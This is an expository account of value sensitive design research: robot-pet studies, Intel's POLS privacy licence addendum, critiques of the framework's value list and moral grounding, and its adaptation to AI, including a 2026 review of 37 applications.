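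Friedman and colleagues recommended including both women and men among the users, the other people affected and the design team. They found 32 articles and papers with empirical results on privacy among 1,574 on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004, and none of the 32 analysed differences between women and men.

### The robot dog AIBO

Sony's robot dog, AIBO, cost about $1,500, and the company said it had "real emotions and instinct". Friedman and Kahn had argued in 1992 that computers have no intentions, which would make Sony's claim false. But owners might still treat AIBO as a companion, and the laboratory studied what they wrote about it in three online forums.

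Kahn, Friedman and Hagman analysed 3,119 postings about AIBO by 182 people. People often discussed what AIBO is made of or essentially is (79%), its mental states, such as intentions and feelings (60%), and its social standing, for instance as a companion (59%). They seldom attributed moral standing to it, such as a right to respect or responsibility for its actions. A fuller paper, *Hardware companions?* (2003), covered 6,438 postings and had the same figures for mental states and social rapport. It divided the talk of essences into technological (75%) and lifelike (49%), so many people must have described AIBO in both ways.

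The 1992 paper had warned that presenting a computer as a person might lead people to treat it as an agent and then to blame it. AIBO's owners wrote in the forums about its mental life but mostly did not hold it responsible for anything, which supports the first part of the warning much better than the second.

However, the absence of moral talk is hard to interpret. Owners of a toy dog have little occasion to discuss whether it deserves blame, so an owner who would say it does if asked may never have written about it. Direct questions are better, like those the laboratory wrote for preschool children about whether AIBO should be blamed for knocking over a glass of water and whether it is all right to hit AIBO. The category of moral standing also combines being wronged with being responsible, and only responsibility was at issue in 1992. Finally, forum members are enthusiasts, and a few wrote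 far more than the rest. Half posted four times or fewer, while one posted 285 times.

Another study from the laboratory suggests that a robot's design affects whether people personify it. The Telegarden was a small garden in Austria that people tended over the internet by controlling a robot arm. The researchers examined three months of conversation among 347 users and found that people did not personify the arm. The arm did not look or behave like an animal, whereas Sony had built AIBO to do both. The comparison is informal because the two groups of users differed in many other ways, but it fits the 1992 advice against designing computers to resemble people.

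The laboratory worried that robot pets might lead children to accept companionship that makes no moral demands on them, whereas a real dog suffers if nobody feeds it. It also hoped that, because robot pets need no care, they could benefit elderly people who can no longer look after an animal. In *Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, Kahn and colleagues distinguished whether robots can really be social from how people relate to them, and they thought the relationship was impoverished, especially morally. The forum data are evidence only of how people relate to robots, so they do not support the argument about computers' lack of intentions.

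### The privacy addendum and the effect on products

In one project the laboratory helped write terms that software developers had to accept. Intel had developed the Privacy-Observant Location System (POLS), which let a phone or other mobile device work out its own position. Intel's *About POLS* contrasted this with phone companies' services, in which the company holds the user's location. But any developer could build POLS into a program that passed the location on. According to a news story that HITB reposted, Intel feared that people might use such programs to track others, including battered spouses.

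An open source licence normally lets developers change software freely and has no terms on the privacy of the people who will use the result. Intel and the laboratory therefore added a privacy addendum to an existing licence, the Eclipse Public License, and Intel released POLS under it in January 2006. To write the addendum, they combined the laboratory's earlier work on informed consent with a threat model, an analysis of how someone might misuse a system. Under Intel's *Privacy License*, anyone who used, copied or distributed the program accepted the terms. Kahn was third of the project paper's five authors, after Friedman and Ian Smith.

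The addendum usefully extends the framework because it is meant to protect a value after the original designers have lost control of the software. But it depends on someone noticing violations and enforcing the licence, and it could matter only if developers adopted POLS. There is little sign that many did. The project's page on SourceForge, which hosts open source software, has no user reviews, although many working programs have none either. Intel's *Context Sensing SDK License Agreement* (2018) again required developers to meet privacy requirements in the products they built. That resembles the 2006 addendum, but Intel could have had other reasons by then, including the data protection laws that the agreement mentions.

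The other findings had even less visible effect on products. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 179 citations of Kahn and colleagues' window paper and 82 of *The watcher and the watched*. The Center for Health Design, which advises on buildings, drew from the window study the lesson that technology in healthcare does not replace the benefits of nature for recovery from stress. In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues proposed a guideline that architects should keep nature within view. They also mentioned talks with Boeing, whose engineers might have liked to save money and fuel by building aircraft without passenger windows, but did not report that Boeing changed any plans. The clearest case of people using a technology from these studies remains the seven offices where the researchers themselves had installed screens.

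## 2009 to 2026: criticism, revision and use in AI ethics

Kahn's last papers on the Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's publication list date from 2009. That year, researchers outside the lab published one of the main criticisms of the framework. Friedman and Hendry, rather than Kahn, answered it and most later ones.

Kahn wrote both of the 2009 papers, which are about robot pets, with Gail Melson, Friedman and others. The list, which covers only the laboratory's own work, runs to 2020 and includes nothing by him after 2009 on the framework or its use in AI. He may have written on these subjects elsewhere. He continued to study people and robots, and in 2011 he published a conference paper with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and others, but without Friedman, on the hypothesis that robots form a new category of being.

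Kahn did not co-write the main texts of this period. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) described 14 methods, and Friedman and Hendry expanded the survey to 17 for their 2019 book. Participants at two workshops, in Aarhus in 2015 and Leiden in 2016, planned the framework's next decade. Kahn attended neither, but Borning attended the second, as did Noëmi Manders-Huits, one of the framework's critics.

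Friedman and Hendry's book names Kahn as an early collaborator and gives Borning the most credit, but it draws on Kahn's ideas. When they ask how designers should take account of animals, ecosystems or social robots, they cite his 1999 book to distinguish valuing other living things for what they offer human beings from valuing them in themselves. They leave open how designers should apply either attitude.

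### The ready-made list

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected to starting research with a list of values. They argued that such a list gives the values on it more weight, and that a researcher who expects to hear about privacy and autonomy may fit people's answers to those words and miss what matters most to them. They wanted researchers to discover values in people's experience instead.

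Friedman, Kahn and Borning had already demoted the list to a heuristic in 2006. Friedman and Hendry went further and agreed that any list favours some values and the groups who see themselves reflected in it. But they thought that without a list, each project would have to define its values from scratch, and designers who had never considered values would have nothing to prompt them. They compared the dispute to one between the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen over human capabilities, the things people are able to do and be. Nussbaum favours a definite list that every country should put in its constitution, while Sen, on one reading, would let each group choose and weigh its own.

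Friedman and Hendry also tried to correct the critics' reading of a sentence in Friedman and Kahn's 2003 handbook chapter. The sentence said that, by including "these values", Friedman and Kahn were suggesting that "they have a distinct claim" on design resources. According to Friedman and Hendry, "they" meant human values in general, and the wording was unfortunately ambiguous. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the sentence, which is about the chapter's 12 values, as the critics had naturally read it.

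Friedman and Hendry had a stronger case when they rejected the claim that a project must begin with a conceptual investigation, since the framework sets no order. Their defence of using a list is reasonable, provided that researchers do revise it. One team, Oliver Burmeister, John Weckert and Christina Williamson, studied older people in Australia and proposed adding freedom to the list, as Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) noted in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*. But the 2019 book reprints the 13 values from 2006 unchanged.

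### Universal values and the researcher's voice

In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Borning, who had helped create the framework, and Michael Muller argued that the framework claimed too much and that this discouraged people from using it. They wanted it to soften its position on universal values and to tie each list of values to the context it came from. They also wanted publications to give more room to participants' voices and to make clear who the researchers were.

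The 2006 chapter was based on the claim that people everywhere hold certain values. In 2019 Friedman and Hendry conceded that value sensitive design has no definitive answer on whether universal values exist, but added that it nudges designers towards well-being, dignity and justice, which they described as values of a universal nature. They reasoned that designers who identify everyone affected by a system, and consider how it might harm or benefit each group, will find conflicts between the groups' interests. The designers then have to decide whose interests matter more, or how to reconcile them, and explain why.

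This applies the universal claim to the procedure instead of the list. The nudge works only if designers already accept that everyone affected deserves consideration. A team could carefully record the harm to a minority and then decide that it matters little. Friedman and Hendry recognized part of this difficulty. They noted that most projects had taken place in the United States and Europe, and asked how an "even-handed, largely individualistic treatment" of stakeholders would fit hierarchical or communal societies.

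Friedman, Harbers and colleagues also left open whether any values are universal, and called for further work on the problems each answer raises. If some values are universal, someone needs the moral authority to say which. If values belong to particular groups, it is unclear whether a design based on one group's values can guide anyone outside that group.

The request about researchers' voices had a more practical result. Friedman and Hendry reported that papers now often include a section on the "researcher stance", where researchers describe their own background and values. In their book, they also count designers among the stakeholders and ask them to state their values openly. This disclosure helps readers judge how the researchers' outlook may have shaped the findings, but it gives participants no more control over the project.

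Friedman and Hendry conceded that the framework had no explicit way of handling differences in power. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues made this the first of their eight challenges, in a section that Borning wrote with four others. Researchers decide which people to hear, in what order, and what counts as data. Many project teams had assumed that existing organisations and laws would support "doing the right thing". The framework has therefore addressed Borning and Muller's objection by changing how researchers report their work, but has done much less to change who makes the decisions.

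### What people value and what is right

Manders-Huits (2011) argued that asking stakeholders what they value does not establish what they ought to value, a problem that better reporting cannot solve. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, who had trained at the Seattle laboratory, later developed the argument. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws three complaints from this work: value sensitive design claims unwarranted moral authority, treats what people value as what they should value, and provides no way to justify choosing one value over another.

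Under the 2006 definition, a value is whatever people consider important in life, so discrimination could qualify. Van de Poel (2024), a philosopher of technology, noted in *Design for values* that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable.

The framework's "value dams and flows" method, which Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2007, illustrates the problem. Under this method, designers should usually include features that most stakeholders want, called flows, and avoid features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, called dams. The method is useful for finding a design that people will accept. But if some residents opposed a translation tool on a council website because they disliked immigrants, their opposition would count as a dam unless the designers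 had some other reason to discount it.

Friedman and Hendry added "a focus on ethics and morality" to the definition of a value. From this, designers can learn what to attend to, but not how to distinguish a moral value from a strong preference. Friedman and Hendry left the choice of ethical theory to each project, which might draw on Buddhism, duties, consequences or the ethics of care. They argued that moral philosophers disagree and that a method tied to one theory would lose people who reject it.

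Some researchers have chosen an ethical theory to guide value sensitive design. Aimee van Wynsberghe based a version for healthcare robots on care ethics. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* explains that she grouped the values of care under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and asked designers to consider the setting, the people involved and the task, such as lifting or feeding. Her approach relies on the theory, together with enough detail about the context, to resolve any conflict between values, which it may not do. For example, a robot that lifts patients more safely might also leave a nurse less attentive to how they feel, and both safety and attention are part of good care.

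Van de Poel proposed a way to scrutinise values without first choosing a complete theory. He argued that the people involved should deliberate together about which values there are good reasons to pursue. Designers should not accept stakeholders' values without question, and neither they nor their clients should decide alone which values are moral. He warned against relying on negotiation, because powerful groups can agree on a design that harms people with less influence or future generations. Joint deliberation would at least make the residents in the example above give reasons for their opposition. It still needs a standard for judging those reasons, and someone has to make sure that weaker groups can take part.

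The 2006 chapter acknowledged that facts about what people value do not entail what is right, and the 2019 definition makes the moral aim more explicit, but neither explains how to get from what people value to what is right. The objection therefore stands. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues still listed as an open question whether the framework should commit to an ethical theory.

### Whether the method works

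Friedman and Hendry assessed their framework by how much it covers, how well it has lasted, how easily others can extend it and how readily practitioners can use it. They concluded that no fatal flaw had appeared. Their evidence on the first three is good. A Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" found 460 new works for 2010 and 935 for 2016, in fields ranging from journalism to energy. The evidence on practical use is thinner, and they acknowledged knowing little about how far companies had adopted the approach. To make the approach easier to use, the laboratory had produced the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 cards with short design exercises and a sand timer.

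None of this shows that the method leads to better technology. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues were more open about this. The early projects, such as the one on cookies, had counted as successes because they showed that such work was possible. The authors now wanted a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones. They also suggested testing whether stakeholders find the resulting designs more acceptable than designs from an ordinary process. That would be a real test of the method, although Manders-Huits had pointed out that an acceptable design is not necessarily a right one.

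### The move into AI

By the late 2010s, people concerned with AI were looking for a method like value sensitive design. Friedman and Hendry cite a 2016 piece in *Nature* in which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo proposed four ways of dealing with AI's social effects, one of which built on value sensitive design. The engineering association IEEE also drew on the method for P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system.

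Friedman, Harbers and colleagues wrote that AI would test the method because a few designers can affect very many people, and can change a system overnight by updating its software. Algorithms that learn may also behave in ways their designers did not foresee, and they act too fast for people to supervise them as they run. They also interact with people and with other algorithms. The group therefore suggested that it might be best to analyse intelligent algorithms as stakeholders in their own right, and cited Kahn's 2011 paper in support.

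The book allows nonhuman stakeholders, including historic buildings and sacred mountaintops, so a stakeholder need not have a mind. But Friedman, Harbers and colleagues went on to ask how designers should balance the values of "technological stakeholders" against those of human ones. This question fits awkwardly with the framework's beginnings, because Friedman and Kahn warned in 1992 against treating computers as agents at all. An algorithm's "values" may just be those its designers chose, and weighing them as the algorithm's own would then hide who chose them.

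In 2018, Friedman and the computational linguist Emily Bender adapted the method to the language datasets used in AI development. They proposed publishing each dataset with a data statement that describes, among other things, whose speech or writing it contains. The aim corresponds to freedom from bias in the 2006 table. Like disclosure in the cookie project, a data statement helps a developer notice that the data leave some speakers out, but it does not remove the bias.

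Also in 2018, Haiyi Zhu and colleagues applied the approach to the design of the algorithm itself and called this value-sensitive algorithm design. In later work on software that analyses students' learning, Bodong Chen and Zhu found it difficult to match a wide range of human values to the available algorithmic options. Choosing among these options requires technical expertise that many stakeholders lack, so they may depend on experts to translate their values into algorithms.

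Steven Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) adapted the phases of design to existing ethical frameworks for AI and extended the method to systems that keep learning after release. Van de Poel later argued more broadly for monitoring technologies in use, because the relevant values can change too. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, raised obvious questions about recorded information. But people also felt that it invaded their privacy when it was not recording, so designers needed to consider privacy of space as well.

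### Thirty-seven applications to AI

*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how researchers have used the original method. Cociancig and Heuer searched Scopus for abstracts that mention value sensitive design and found 474 publications from 2000 to 2024. They kept 37 that carried out at least one of the three investigations on an AI system. They excluded 155 that had applied none, which suggests that many authors invoke the approach without following it. They also excluded studies that modified the method, so the results do not show how effective adaptations such as Zhu's are.

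Of the 37 studies, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds. Only one reported repeating a design phase. That count seems strict, because Cociancig and Heuer also describe several studies that refined prototypes after feedback. Still, the record is weak for a method whose investigations are supposed to correct one another. Repetition matters even more when a system changes after release.

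The review defines AI broadly. Kahn co-authored one of the studies, a 2000 paper with Friedman on augmented reality, which many people would not call AI. Only one study mentions generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for current systems.

These results help to judge the old dispute about the list of values in the 2006 table. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15, but none addressed universal usability. Researchers also found values missing from the table, and in some fields these were the most common.

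| Field | Most frequent values | In the 2006 table? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Autonomy (5 of 7 studies), privacy (4 of 7) | Both |
| Transport | Safety (3 of 4) | No |
| Consumer products | Security (3 of 9) | No |
| Public services | Transparency and autonomy (4 of 5 each) | Only autonomy |

Safety overlaps with human welfare, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the list clearly did not stop researchers from finding other values, as Le Dantec and colleagues had feared it might. It is less clear who found these values, because Cociancig and Heuer report that most values came more often from researchers or the literature than from participants, but later conclude that neither source was generally preferred.

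The least developed step was turning a value into a technical requirement. Engin Bozdag and van de Poel, writing about online news recommendations, acknowledged that a value can usually be translated into requirements in more than one way. Van de Poel showed why the choice matters using the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete them after a while. If it means control, users need a way to decide who sees which data and to change those decisions later. If it means that information should stay in its proper context, the app should let a doctor see medical data but not an employer. The 2006 table defines privacy as control, so a team that copies the definition has already made part of this choice.

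Only two of the 37 studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory. Cociancig and Heuer observed that in practice a theory mainly replaces the framework's list of values with another list and a ranking. They still thought some projects would benefit from an explicit theory, and outlined two studies to show the difference.

The first concerns a self-driving car and uses the theory of meaningful human control, which holds that a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and that its actions must be traceable to a person. The researchers would look for values in the literature and in public debate, then test mock-ups with stakeholders. The mock-ups might include a driver override and alerts that explain the car's decisions. The traceability requirement resembles what Friedman and Kahn wanted in 1992, but here it leads to specific features that a team can test.

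The second outline, for a psychotherapy chatbot, uses no particular theory. The research team would identify the stakeholders in an internal workshop and interview users about their values. It would then hold focus groups with psychotherapists on matters such as data storage and the chatbot's emotional responses, build a prototype, compare it with an existing chatbot and repeat the process. This covers all three investigations. But the researchers alone would decide who counts as a stakeholder, a kind of power that Borning and his co-authors had asked the field to examine. The plan also has no rule for settling conflicts between users and therapists, for example if users wanted a warmer chatbot and therapists thought the warmth would make users dependent on it.
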